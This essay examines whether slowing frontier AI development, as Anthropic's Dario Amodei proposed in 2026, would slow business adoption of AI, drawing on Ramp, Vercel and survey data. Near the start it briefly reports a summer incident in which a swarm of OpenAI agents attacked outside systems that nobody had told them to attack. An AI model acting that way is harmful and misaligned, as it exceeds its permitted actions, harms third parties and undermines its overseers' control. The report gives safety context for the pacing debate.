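# Would slowing frontier AI development slow the adoption of AI?

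## What are the two slowdowns, and who says they are different?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. A few companies, called frontier labs, train these models; the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Other companies and private users adopt the released models, some within days, others much later or never. The speed at which the best models improve is therefore different from the speed at which everyone else adopts AI. In September 2026 the heads of the leading labs called for slower improvement of the best models, and some observers replied that businesses would hardly notice.

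The call began on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), urged companies and governments to slow the growth of models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He calls this pacing. Two developments had persuaded him: AI's growing part in building its successors, and an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems that nobody had told them to attack.

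Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, each frontier lab would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which at Anthropic means desks, badges and company laptops, as The Indian Express reported. The evaluators would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of that coordination is legally difficult, and Amodei expects it to need government support. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China. He would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons,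 and might later seek a mutual "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves.

Amodei wrote that progress "will still seem fast" under pacing, which does not mean halting training or technical progress. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. In a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. As a first voluntary measure, he wrote, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared the plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he found the measure so small that he now thought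 85 km/h more accurate than 50. The measure restricts only the lab's own research, so customers would not feel it directly.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed within hours, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026), and Altman promised evaluators the same access at his company.

### Mikhailov's argument

The reply that concerns adoption appeared in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, for which the trade publication asked several people in and around the industry what they made of the alarm. One was Maya Mikhailov, co-founder and chief executive of Savvi AI, a company that sells AI to businesses. Slowing frontier development, she said, is not the same as slowing adoption. Her case comes to this:

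1. Most enterprise customers do not use the newest models.
2. Most do not come close to exhausting the capacity of the models they have.
3. So enterprises will go on adopting AI even when they have no newer models to deploy.

She made the remark about unused capacity while arguing that the labs have a financial reason to slow down, but it also supports this conclusion. Her work gives her a close view of how companies use AI, but also a reason to want them to keep using it.

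Both premises describe the present, but the conclusion is a forecast. It follows only if something other than better models leads firms to adopt AI or use more of it, and Mikhailov does not state that assumption. Suppose a bank uses last year's model, and only lightly, because the model makes too many mistakes to handle loan files. Both of her premises are true of that bank, but it is waiting for a better model, and a capability slowdown would make it wait longer.

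Other commentators do supply the missing step. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is increasingly organisational. Companies have to connect models to their own data, fit them into existing systems and redesign the work around them, which is slow whatever the labs do. On this view, firms would still have a long backlog of worthwhile projects if frontier development stopped tomorrow. The Business Times' *Making AI trustworthy does not constrain growth*, an opinion piece on large Asian firms, says the constraint is "deployability", roughly whether a company can safely give an agent access to its payroll or customer records. If these writers are right about what holds firms back, Mikhailov's conclusion follows quite easily, though if they are only partly right, it follows only for some firms and some uses.

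PYMNTS also made a stronger claim than Mikhailov did. She said enterprises "won't stop adopting AI". PYMNTS wrote in its headline that a slowdown won't *slow* adoption, and went further in a summary above the article, writing that a slower frontier "changes nothing for enterprises". If firms kept adopting AI at half their former speed, her statement would be true and the headline false. The headline is the claim worth testing, since hardly anyone expects businesses to give up AI because the next model is late.

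### What counts as a slowdown

In a capability slowdown, the best models improve more slowly than before. Existing models stay available, and better ones still arrive, but later. In an adoption slowdown, people and organisations start using AI, or increase their use of it, more slowly than before. AI use can still be at a record high during an adoption slowdown, because it can keep growing at a lower rate.

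Neither slowdown is easy to observe. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Emilie Schario, a vice-president of engineering at the software company Anaconda, said in IT Brew's *The industry wants AI to slow down* that she could not describe a slowdown because people do not agree on what the word means. It could mean an end to new models or just some added regulation. Mikhailov's forecast is much more likely to hold if the slowdown is a two-week delay inside one lab than if it is two years without a better model.

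Adoption has at least three dimensions. Breadth is how many organisations use AI at all, intensity is how much each of them uses it or spends on it, and depth is how far each has rebuilt its work around it.

Ramp, a financial technology company that can see what its business customers pay for, has data on both breadth and intensity. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that 55.9 per cent of the firms Ramp tracks paid for AI in September 2026, up 0.62 percentage points in a month. New customers were arriving much more slowly than before, and Ramp's economist concluded that further growth would have to come from intensity. In August and September, intensity appeared to slow when measured by spending, but not when measured in tokens, the units of text, each about three quarters of an English word, that labs use to count and bill the use of their models. Firms used more tokens, but their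 spending on them hardly grew, mainly because prices had fallen.

Depth is the hardest of the three to measure. The National cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which 88 per cent of surveyed organisations reported using AI in at least one business function, while the use of agents (programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision) was in single digits in almost every function. Agent use is a rough measure of depth, since a firm can reorganise itself around simpler tools. Still, the gap between the two figures is large enough to show that adoption can be nearly complete by one measure and barely begun by another. A capability slowdown might not change the number of firms that pay for AI, but it might delay the point at which they trust an agent with a whole process.

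Either slowdown can happen without the other. For example, an insurer might use a model to summarise claims in one of its twenty branches. If the labs released nothing better for a year, the insurer could spend that year connecting the model to its records and training its staff, and then open the system to the other nineteen branches. Its use of AI would grow faster than ever, even though the model had not improved.

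The reverse happened in 2025, when the frontier advanced quickly while adoption in America went flat or fell. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, cite an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. It found that the length of software task models could complete, measured by the time a person would need, was doubling about every seven months. According to Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, Jon Hartley of Stanford and colleagues found that 37 per cent of Americans used generative AI at work in September, down from 46 per cent in June. The magazine's own estimate from Census Bureau data showed a drop of one percentage point, to 11 per cent. Economists dispute which of these surveys comes nearest to the true level of use, but the surveys all showed that growth had stalled. Ramp's figures suggest the stall did not last, since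 they levelled off at about 40 per cent in 2025 but were well above 50 per cent a year later.

### Three readings of "distinct"

When Mikhailov says the two slowdowns are not the same, she may mean that the terms mean different things, that one slowdown does not affect the other, or that they address different risks.

Slowing frontier development and slowing adoption obviously mean different things, as the insurer and the 2025 surveys show, but one could still cause the other, just as a drought ruins a wheat harvest. In a debate, a listener who accepts the difference in meaning may come away feeling that he has also accepted that the two are independent.

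The two slowdowns are independent in effect if slowing the frontier would not change the rate of adoption. This is a causal claim, so definitions can't settle it. Testing it requires evidence about which models firms use, what holds back their adoption, and how they responded to past jumps in capability. The answer may also depend on the period considered, since a link too weak to notice over six months could be strong over five years.

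If adoption does depend on the frontier, a slowdown there could either slow adoption or speed it up. Adoption would slow if many firms are like the bank with the loan files. But Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argue that limits on automated AI research need not slow innovation overall, because talent and computing power could move to spreading AI through other fields. They propose that policy should create incentives for this move, and do not say that it would happen without them. Schario similarly expects that customers that have fallen behind would get a chance to catch up. People who say that businesses have nothing to fear tend to confuse the claim that a slowdown would speed up adoption with the claim that adoption is independent of the frontier.

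Slow adoption may also slow frontier development. Chris Selland, a lecturer in entrepreneurship whom PYMNTS also interviewed, thinks it makes economic sense for labs to push the frontier only as fast as the market can absorb it, so he expects the pace to moderate by itself.

The reading about risk starts from another of Mikhailov's observations, that the labs are worried about something other than what their customers use. On this view, a capability slowdown addresses dangers from models more powerful than those now in offices, but not harm from the way people use existing ones. That needs separate evidence, chiefly about which models have behaved dangerously and where. It also affects whether it would be good for adoption to continue undisturbed during a slowdown. If the dangers lie in unreleased models, this would be good for everyone, because the labs could take their time and customers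 would lose nothing. But if some of the dangers lie in models that businesses already run, a slowdown that didn't affect adoption would not reduce them.

### The "AI summer" of 2023

Supporters of a slowdown used a form of this argument long before Mikhailov did. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures. It asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but said this was not a pause on AI development in general. Humanity could now enjoy an "AI summer", the letter said, "in which we reap the rewards" of the powerful systems it had already created and society gets a chance to adapt. Nine days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter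 Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) said explicitly that the pause implied no ban on using systems already on the market.

The signatories hoped for this summer but gave no evidence that businesses would spend the time that way. They wanted researchers to focus on making current systems more accurate, reliable and safe, which would presumably have made those systems easier to adopt. The labs did not pause, so the effect on adoption was never tested.

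Amodei has since said that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them. Something similar may be true of adoption. A firm limited to GPT-4 for a few years would have run out of profitable uses much sooner than one limited to the models of late 2026. If so, the promise of an AI summer is more believable now than when the institute first made it.

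### What hangs on the answer

The case against slowing down is largely about what would be lost. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that President Trump answered Amodei's essay with "whoever wins AI, wins", and that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned that China would overtake the United States under a moratorium. The panel on ChinaTalk discussed the loss of cancer cures from an eighteen-month pause. Even Fist and Khan, who want the government to prepare for pacing, call it a drastic step because of the benefits AI could bring.

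Only some of these harms depend on slower adoption. Firms' productivity gains from using AI clearly depend on adoption, so if adoption continued as before, those gains would survive and a slowdown would do less harm than its opponents say. But a medicine that only a future model could discover would come later, however much offices used current models. The worry about China is also largely separate from adoption, and Amodei addresses it with tighter controls on chip exports and protection against the theft of models. He also rejects having American labs slow down alone while Chinese labs are free to advance.

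A great deal of money does depend on adoption. Mint reported in late 2025 that, by JPMorgan Chase's estimate, big technology firms would need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue to justify their planned infrastructure spending by 2030. They were then earning about $50 billion a year from AI, and most of the difference would have to come from businesses.

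## Do businesses use the newest and most capable models?

Mikhailov's first premise is that most enterprise customers "aren't even using the state-of-the-art models", as she told PYMNTS. Whether she is right depends on whether one counts firms, tokens or dollars. Suppose a software company sends a billion tokens a month to the best model on sale, while nine dentists' offices send a few thousand each to a cheap one. Nine of the ten firms don't use the best model, but it gets almost all the tokens and an even larger share of the money. Taken literally, her premise is about the number of firms, which measures the breadth of adoption, while tokens and dollars are better guides to its intensity.

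"State-of-the-art" is ambiguous too, because labs sell several lines of models at once. Anthropic's run from Haiku, the cheapest, through Sonnet and Opus to Fable, and OpenAI's run from Luna through Terra and Sol to Astra. A top-tier model is one from a lab's most capable lines, which in Ramp's data are Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra. An Opus model that Anthropic has since replaced twice still counts as top-tier, while a newly released Haiku does not.

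### Where the figures come from

Much of the public evidence on what American firms buy comes from Ramp, whose customers pay bills through its corporate cards and invoice software. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) used payments by more than 70,000 firms, and by October the sample had passed 85,000. Ramp reads the items on each receipt or bill and counts a firm as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product. Ramp (2026) warns that this misses firms whose staff use free tools or personal accounts.

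According to Ramp, software start-ups make up less than a tenth of its customers, and the rest include churches, building firms and Visa. But its customers are growing faster than the average American firm, adopt new technology sooner, and tend to be larger. This bias strengthens Mikhailov's argument, because if firms on Ramp mostly do without the best models, the slower and smaller firms outside it probably do too.

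A card payment to Anthropic does not show which model the customer used, so Ramp gets that information from a smaller group of firms that have connected their accounts at the labs to its product for managing token costs. Ramp says this group does not represent all the AI spending it sees, though the results point in the same direction. The group is also more technical than the main sample, so Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, thinks his figures overstate the use of the most expensive models.

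The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because a firm that installs a tool for controlling AI costs is presumably worried about them and may give up expensive models sooner than other firms would. In July, Ramp advertised that one in three firms using the tool had found work that a cheaper model could do equally well (Ramp 2026). A month later, it launched Router, a service that sends each request to the cheapest adequate model (Ramp 2026). Ramp has a commercial interest in persuading firms that they overpay for top-tier models, though none of this makes the data wrong.

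### How many firms use them?

Nobody seems to publish the share of all firms that use a top-tier model. The closest measure in Ramp's data is AI spending per employee, which covers only firms that pay for AI. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that the median firm spent $16.32 per employee in October. The figure was $801 for the top 10 per cent and about $10,200 for the top 1 per cent, more than 600 times the median.

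These sums show that the median firm uses AI lightly, but not which model it uses. In July firms paid roughly $10 per million tokens for Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable model on general sale. At that price $16.32 buys about 1.6 million tokens, or about 1.2 million words of input and output. An office worker who asks a chatbot a few questions a day would be unlikely to use that many in a month, though a coding agent could use them quickly. Many small customers also pay by subscription, and a seat can cost the same whichever available model the employee picks. Low spending is therefore better evidence for Mikhailov's second premise, about unused capacity, than for her first.

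A more direct count comes from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications and runs AI Gateway, a service through which software developers reach models from many labs. Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* (2026) give the share of teams that used each model between mid-August and mid-November:

| Model | Share of teams that used it | Share of teams whose main model it was |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 19.0% | 12.2% |
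| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15.8% | 6.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15.4% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 11.6% | 5.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.2% | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.6% | 3.8% |

Jev is a specialised model that makes structured decisions inside software and writes no free text. Opus 5.5 is the only top-tier model among the ten that reached the most teams. Anthropic released it on 22 September, more than a month into the period, which put it at a disadvantage. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026), which covers only October, puts it at 18 per cent, against 26 per cent for Sonnet 5.5.

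Teams use several models, so adding up the first column would not give the share that use any top-tier model. The second column is more helpful because each team has only one main model, the one that handles most of its tokens. Vercel lists nine main models, and the eight that are not top-tier account for about 44 per cent of teams. The half of teams whose main model is not listed are spread over many models, each with a share below 2.5 per cent, and only some of those can be top-tier. So most teams on the gateway very likely do most of their work on models cheaper than the top-tier ones.

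Mikhailov is probably right by number of firms, though the evidence is indirect. She was speaking of enterprises, which usually means large companies, and neither Ramp's median firm nor a typical team of developers on Vercel is that large. Counts of direct customers also miss firms that use a model through another company's product. Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Anthropic did not name them, but they were probably the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which sell other companies access to its models. A manufacturer whose programmers use Copilot may run a top-tier model every day without paying a lab directly.

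### How much of the work do they do?

Measured by tokens, businesses use top-tier models about half the time. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that these models' share of tokens peaked at 53 per cent in August and fell below half, to 45 per cent, by early September, which was still more than at the start of July. Businesses told Ramp that they had made cheaper models the company-wide default because those models performed well enough. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that firms whose bills rose as more employees experimented with AI also found cheaper models good enough.

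The best-known evidence that businesses mostly do not use the newest and most capable models comes from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis*. It found that, a month after launch, Fable 5 made up only 6 per cent of the tokens that firms bought from Anthropic and 11.4 per cent of their spending on Anthropic's models. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, made up 25 per cent of the tokens they bought from OpenAI and 23 per cent of their spending on its models. Kharazian considered Fable 5 the best model ever released, and concluded that firms had reached the limit of what they would pay for performance.

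But that first month was unusual. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and withdrew it on 12 June to comply with a US export-control directive. Access resumed on 1 July. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) found that in the four days before the suspension, the model received 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8, so developers were interested in it. Fable 5 also cost about twice as much per token as Sol, and according to Mint, some users objected to its guardrails.

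Later spending suggests that price mattered a great deal. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that Fable 5's share of spending on Vercel's gateway fell from 13.2 per cent in July to 4.9 per cent in August, and that nine in ten of the teams that had used it cut back. More of them moved to Opus 5 than to any other model. Opus 5 cost about half as much and was also newer, having been released by Anthropic in July. These customers rejected the most expensive model but stayed in the top tier, so Fable's low share is weak evidence that they didn't care about using frontier models.

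A high price does not always deter customers. GPT-6 Astra reached Vercel's gateway on 3 September at twice the price of Sol, and two days later it accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models there. In its first twelve days it accounted for 7.7 per cent of spending on the whole gateway, compared with 3.7 per cent for Fable 5.1, which had come out two days earlier at the same price.

If only the single best model counts as state-of-the-art, the premise is true by every measure. But this strictest reading also makes it nearly trivial, because several labs each sell four or more lines of models, and no single model is likely to account for most use or spending. On Vercel's gateway, Opus 5.5 was the top model by spending in October, with just over 14 per cent.

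### Where does the money go?

Measured by spending, businesses mostly use top-tier models. According to Ramp, these models accounted for 69.5 per cent of spending in October, up from 67.7 per cent in September. They handled about 45 per cent of tokens in early September, so a top-tier token must have cost roughly two and a half times as much as other tokens, on average. The price gap was wider among OpenAI's models on Vercel's gateway, where Astra and Sol accounted for 27 per cent of tokens and 71 per cent of spending in the first half of September.

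Most of this money comes from engineering teams, which accounted for 72 per cent of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service and support teams accounted for 13.3 per cent, up from 0.8 per cent in June, and Ramp expects them to favour fast, cheap models. So if AI keeps spreading from programmers to the rest of the company, the top tier's share of spending could fall even as its sales grow.

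Firms that pay extra for a model usually must think they need it, but some may pay extra only because an engineer never changed a default setting. The third of firms that found work they could move to cheaper models had evidently been paying for some capability they didn't need. The 69.5 per cent figure is a good measure of what firms buy, but it probably overstates what they need.

### What revenue concentration can prove

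PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* supports Mikhailov's premise with another finding from Ramp, that the top 1 per cent of businesses account for 80 per cent of business spending on the two labs. According to PYMNTS, Kharazian said he had seen nothing like it in any other category of software.

Ramp's data on revenue concentration cannot support the premise, because it measures how much firms spend, not which models they buy. In a hypothetical town of a hundred firms, a call centre puts millions of conversations through the cheapest model and pays 80 per cent of the town's AI bill. The other ninety-nine firms are law offices, each of which pays a little for the best model available. Revenue is as concentrated as in Ramp's data, yet nearly every firm uses a top-tier model. If the call centre and the law offices swapped models, nearly every firm would use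 a cheap one, and the concentration would not change.

Combined with the share of spending that goes to top-tier models, however, the concentration does reveal something about the biggest spenders. Let *x* be the fraction of its AI spending that the top 1 per cent devotes to top-tier models, and *y* the same fraction for everyone else. Out of every $100 spent, the top 1 per cent pays $80 and the rest pay $20, and $69.50 goes to top-tier models, so

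80*x* + 20*y* = 69.5.

Whatever the other firms buy, the top 1 per cent of spenders put between 62 and 87 per cent of their money (*x*) into top-tier models. The share is lowest if the other firms buy only top-tier models (*y* = 1). Those firms then account for $20 of the $69.50 spent on the top tier, and the top 1 per cent must account for the remaining $49.50, which is 62 per cent of the $80 they spend. If the other firms buy no top-tier models (*y* = 0), the top 1 per cent must account for all $69.50, or 87 per cent of their spending.

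The equation gives no information about the other 99 per cent of firms, because *y* can take any value from 0 to 1. Ramp's dollar figures would look the same if none of those firms had ever used a top-tier model. The figures are therefore compatible with Mikhailov's premise about the number of firms, but they show that it leaves out the customers who matter most to the labs' revenue.

The 62 per cent floor is less certain than the calculation implies, because its two inputs come from different samples. The 80 per cent figure is based on card and invoice payments to two labs, including subscriptions. The 69.5 per cent figure is based on records of which models firms used, which Ramp has only for the smaller and more technical group. If top-tier models took only 50 per cent of spending across all firms, the floor would drop to 37.5 per cent.

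There is also a much lower estimate of the concentration. Freedom Bunker cites YipitData, a market-research firm, for the finding that Anthropic's top 1 per cent of customers generated 46 per cent of its revenue in August, up from 25 per cent a year earlier. That covers one lab and perhaps a different mix of customers. Putting it into the same equation changes the answer for both groups:

| Share of spending by the top 1 per cent | Top-tier share of what they spend | Top-tier share of what everyone else spends |
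|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% to 87% | 0% to 100% |
| 46% | 34% to 100% | 44% to 100% |

At the lower concentration, even if the biggest spenders bought only top-tier models, everyone else would have to spend at least 44 per cent of their money on the top tier to bring the total up to 69.5 per cent. PYMNTS's inference is therefore backwards in one respect. The more concentrated the revenue, the lower the minimum share that ordinary firms must be spending on top-tier models, and the less anyone can tell about what those firms buy.

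Ramp counts only a few hundred firms in the top 1 per cent, most of them backed by venture capital and working in technology, finance or technical services. It has not published how many of these firms build AI into products that they sell to other businesses. If many do, part of the 80 per cent is really spending by ordinary firms that reaches the labs through their software suppliers. Slower frontier development would then affect those ordinary firms through the same suppliers, even if they had never chosen a model themselves.

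### Why pay for a more capable model?

The largest published study of how customers choose between models, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), is from a year earlier. It analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a marketplace offering over 300 models through one connection. The data included each request's model, token count and cost, but not its text. Most of the analysis covers November 2024 to November 2025.

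Aubakirova and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's price and its use. Across all models, a 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $1.96 per million tokens, thirteen times the price of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, yet customers used it about one and a half times as much. The researchers attribute this to the value of the work. If a model writes code that saves a developer an hour, a few dollars of tokens hardly matter, and a cheaper model that fails more often is poor value.

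The explanation is plausible, especially for engineering, which still accounts for most of the spending on Ramp. But the line could be flat even if customers care about price. Better models tend to cost more, so their higher price may reduce use by about as much as their higher quality increases it. We also can't infer from this finding how customers would react if one model became cheaper while its quality stayed the same.

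Even in 2025, when customers were paying for quality, there was a limit to what they would pay, and they mostly chose models one step below the most capable. GPT-5 Pro, at about $35 per million tokens, had less than a thousandth of the use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though GPT-5 Pro was still very new. The expensive models that sold in volume were from Anthropic's Sonnet line, which Ramp now counts as standard. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4, which was more capable and more expensive.

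Aubakirova and colleagues predicted that buyers would become more sensitive to price as models became more similar in quality. The shift from Fable 5 back to Opus 5 fits that prediction. So does the change on OpenRouter, where about 84 per cent of tokens went to models below the state of the art by August 2026, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. Six models accounted for 80 per cent of the volume, and he estimates that they delivered about 77 per cent of the frontier's performance at a fortieth of Fable 5's price.

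However, OpenRouter's customers are not a sample of businesses. They include many hobbyists, and role-play and storytelling made up more than half the use of open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) in the 2025 study. OpenRouter's data also leaves out most use by large companies. Tunguz's 84 per cent should therefore not be used as an estimate of the share of business use.

The study also followed customers over time, and the results complicate Mikhailov's premise. Most people who tried a model soon left it. But around 40 per cent of those who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active five months later, a far higher share than among people who started later. Aubakirova and colleagues think these early users had work that no previous model could do, and stayed with the first one that could. They inferred this from the retention figures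 alone, and early users may simply be more committed. If their explanation is right, some of the firms now using older models adopted AI because those models were once the frontier. Someone surveying what these firms use today would wrongly take them as evidence that the frontier does not matter.

### How old are the models in use?

Ramp's top tier mixes new releases with old ones, so its figures cannot show whether firms use the newest models. Vercel's data can show this, at least for developers. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel* reports that more than half of the requests to language models on Vercel's gateway went to models less than two months old, up from under three in ten. Use of a typical model peaks within a month of release, and Vercel gives models a half-life of about six weeks. Within a month of that peak, three in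 four of the teams that used the model have switched to another, and four in five of those that switch choose a newer one.

Clubic points out that this sample exaggerates the turnover, because the gateway's main attraction is easy switching and so it draws customers who want to switch. A bank that has spent months testing one model for its loan department would switch far more slowly. Old models also remain in use on the gateway, mostly for cheap and routine jobs. This autumn, 7 per cent of teams still used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which dates from 2025.

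But firms that would rather keep using an older model cannot do so for long. Anthropic released seven Opus models in about fifteen months, according to AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2026), and retired Opus 4.1 on 5 August, less than a year after releasing it. It guarantees customers only sixty days' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI can change the model behind the name Sol, Terra or Luna, so a customer may get a newer one without choosing to switch. A firm listed as an Opus buyer in Ramp's October figures is therefore probably using a model no more than about a year old.

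Mikhailov's premise thus holds up better for the most capable models than for the newest. The Vercel teams that passed over Opus 5.5 mostly used Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which are recent releases from the same labs. Such firms don't need the most capable models today, but they do depend on a steady supply of new, cheap ones. A capability slowdown would leave them unaffected only if that supply continued.

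## How much of what existing models can do is still unused, and why?

Mikhailov's other premise is that most firms are far from using everything their current models can do. The gap between what available models can do and what people use them for is called the capability overhang. If it is large, firms can keep finding new uses for AI without a better model. But a firm may leave a capability unused because nobody has tried it yet, or because someone tried it and found it wasn't worth the trouble. Most surveys don't show which is the case because they measure only use, which is equally low in both.

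Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, offer a simple model that helps to keep these cases apart. A worker uses AI for a task only if

*g* > *c*,

where *g* is the gain in productivity and *c* is what it costs that worker to adopt AI for that task. Part of the cost is common to everyone who does the task, such as a rule against giving a chatbot confidential data. Part belongs to the worker, who may lack the skill or distrust the technology, and the rest varies from task to task.

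A better model raises *g*, while training, approval and access to company data lower *c*. A claims clerk who could save half an hour a week by having a model draft her letters might not do so because setting this up would take more time than it saves. Either a better model or a short course might change that. During a capability slowdown, adoption can still grow as *c* falls. Mikhailov's forecast therefore holds only if there are many tasks for which *g* is already large and *c* is the only obstacle.

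### What the surveys count

Published rates of AI adoption in American business at the end of 2025 ranged from 18 to 78 per cent. Allen (2026) compared three surveys for the Federal Reserve in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. According to the Census Bureau, 18 per cent of firms used AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey of individuals, run by Bick and others, 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. An Atlanta Fed survey of executives implied that 78 per cent of the workforce was at firms that used AI.

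Allen thinks the main reason is what each survey counts. Firms with 250 or more employees make up less than 1 per cent of American firms but employ 56 per cent of the workers, and they are the most likely to use AI. A survey that counts every firm once gives them almost no weight. But this can't be the whole explanation, because *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) weighted the Census answers by employment and still got only 32 per cent, 46 points below the executives' figure. Much of the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions and from who answers them. Only about one in ten firms answered the Census questions, and executives may feel some pressure to report that they use AI.

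The wording of a survey question affects how much AI use it finds. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about any business function. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that the share of the largest firms answering yes rose from around 12 per cent in September 2025 to around 30 per cent by February. In October 2026 an executive order led the bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its questionnaire. The new term seems to have made little difference. The Census figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* show 24.6 per cent of firms using AI just before the change, then 24.2 and 25.0 per cent.

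The Stanford AI Index's figure of 88 per cent comes from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. The figure is again nearly nine in ten in the survey's 2026 edition, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026). More than a third of the respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, according to Diario TI's *Impacto financiero de la IA*, so the survey is weak evidence about the typical firm.

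McKinsey's figures on agents aren't all directly comparable. The single-digit rates in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) are for organisations that had scaled agents within one particular function, though the technology sector reached 24 per cent in software engineering. The new survey's 40 per cent is the share of large organisations scaling agents in at least one function. That share was 27 per cent a year earlier, so the increase is substantial but much smaller than a comparison with the single-digit rates suggests. The share among smaller organisations didn't change.

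The share of working hours spent using AI is a better measure of how intensively people use it. The National's figure of 5.7 per cent comes from the St Louis Fed, and The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the newer value from the same series.

| What is counted | Earlier | Latest | Source of latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any function | 17.3% (November 2025) | 25.0% (1 November 2026) | Kent Applied |
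| The same, firms with 250 or more employees | about 30% (February 2026) | 40.7% (October 2026) | Willison |
| US workers using generative AI for their jobs | 41% (November 2025) | 45% (May 2026) | Bick and colleagues |
| Organisations scaling AI across the enterprise | 38% (2025) | 44% (2026) | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Large organisations scaling agents somewhere | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) | Tinkoff and colleagues |
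| Smaller organisations scaling agents somewhere | 22% (2025) | 22% (2026) | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| US working hours assisted by generative AI | 5.7% (August 2025) | 6.3% (second quarter of 2026) | The FRED Blog |

If 45 per cent of workers account for that 6.3 per cent of hours, AI assists them for about 14 per cent of their working time. If everyone else used it just as much, the share of all hours would rise to 14 per cent, a little more than double. Even that is too high an estimate, since the non-users include cleaners and lorry drivers, who have less work that AI can help with. If the unused capability of existing models is much larger than this, most of it must lie in work that present users could still hand over to AI.

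The hours figure, though, measures only the time people spend using AI. An agent that does a week's analysis overnight adds hardly anything to that time. As firms move from chatbots to agents, the figure may increasingly understate how much work AI does.

### Possible uses and actual uses

A more direct test compares the tasks models could help with to the tasks people use them for. Economists have scored tasks by their "exposure" to AI. In one widely used scheme, a task is exposed if assessors think a model of GPT-4's ability could at least double a worker's productivity on it. Bick and colleagues compared several such scores with survey answers from nearly 14,000 employed Americans, collected in four waves from August 2025 to May 2026. Each respondent saw the ten most important tasks of their occupation, marked the ones they performed, and then marked those for which they regularly used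 generative AI.

Workers used AI for a wide range of tasks, but the share of workers using it for a given task exceeded half in only 2.8 per cent of tasks. The share was highest, at 61 per cent, for reading documents to gather technical information. Exposure to AI explained between 7 and 44 per cent of the variation in use between tasks, depending on the exposure score. Clerical work had high exposure but relatively little use, perhaps because of privacy rules or the workers' modest technical skills.

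The best evidence for an overhang is that people who do much the same work differ in whether they use AI. In two fifths of occupations, between 20 and 50 per cent of workers use generative AI. They can all buy the same models, so the models' limits can't easily explain why one accountant uses AI and another does not, unless their work differs more than their job titles suggest. Bick and colleagues also found that experienced users applied AI to more tasks, and that people with one task well suited to AI were more likely to use it for their others. They suspect that workers make a one-time effort to learn the technology and then apply it more widely in their jobs. If so, workers would keep using AI for more tasks for a while even if models stopped improving, which is the mechanism Mikhailov's argument depends on.

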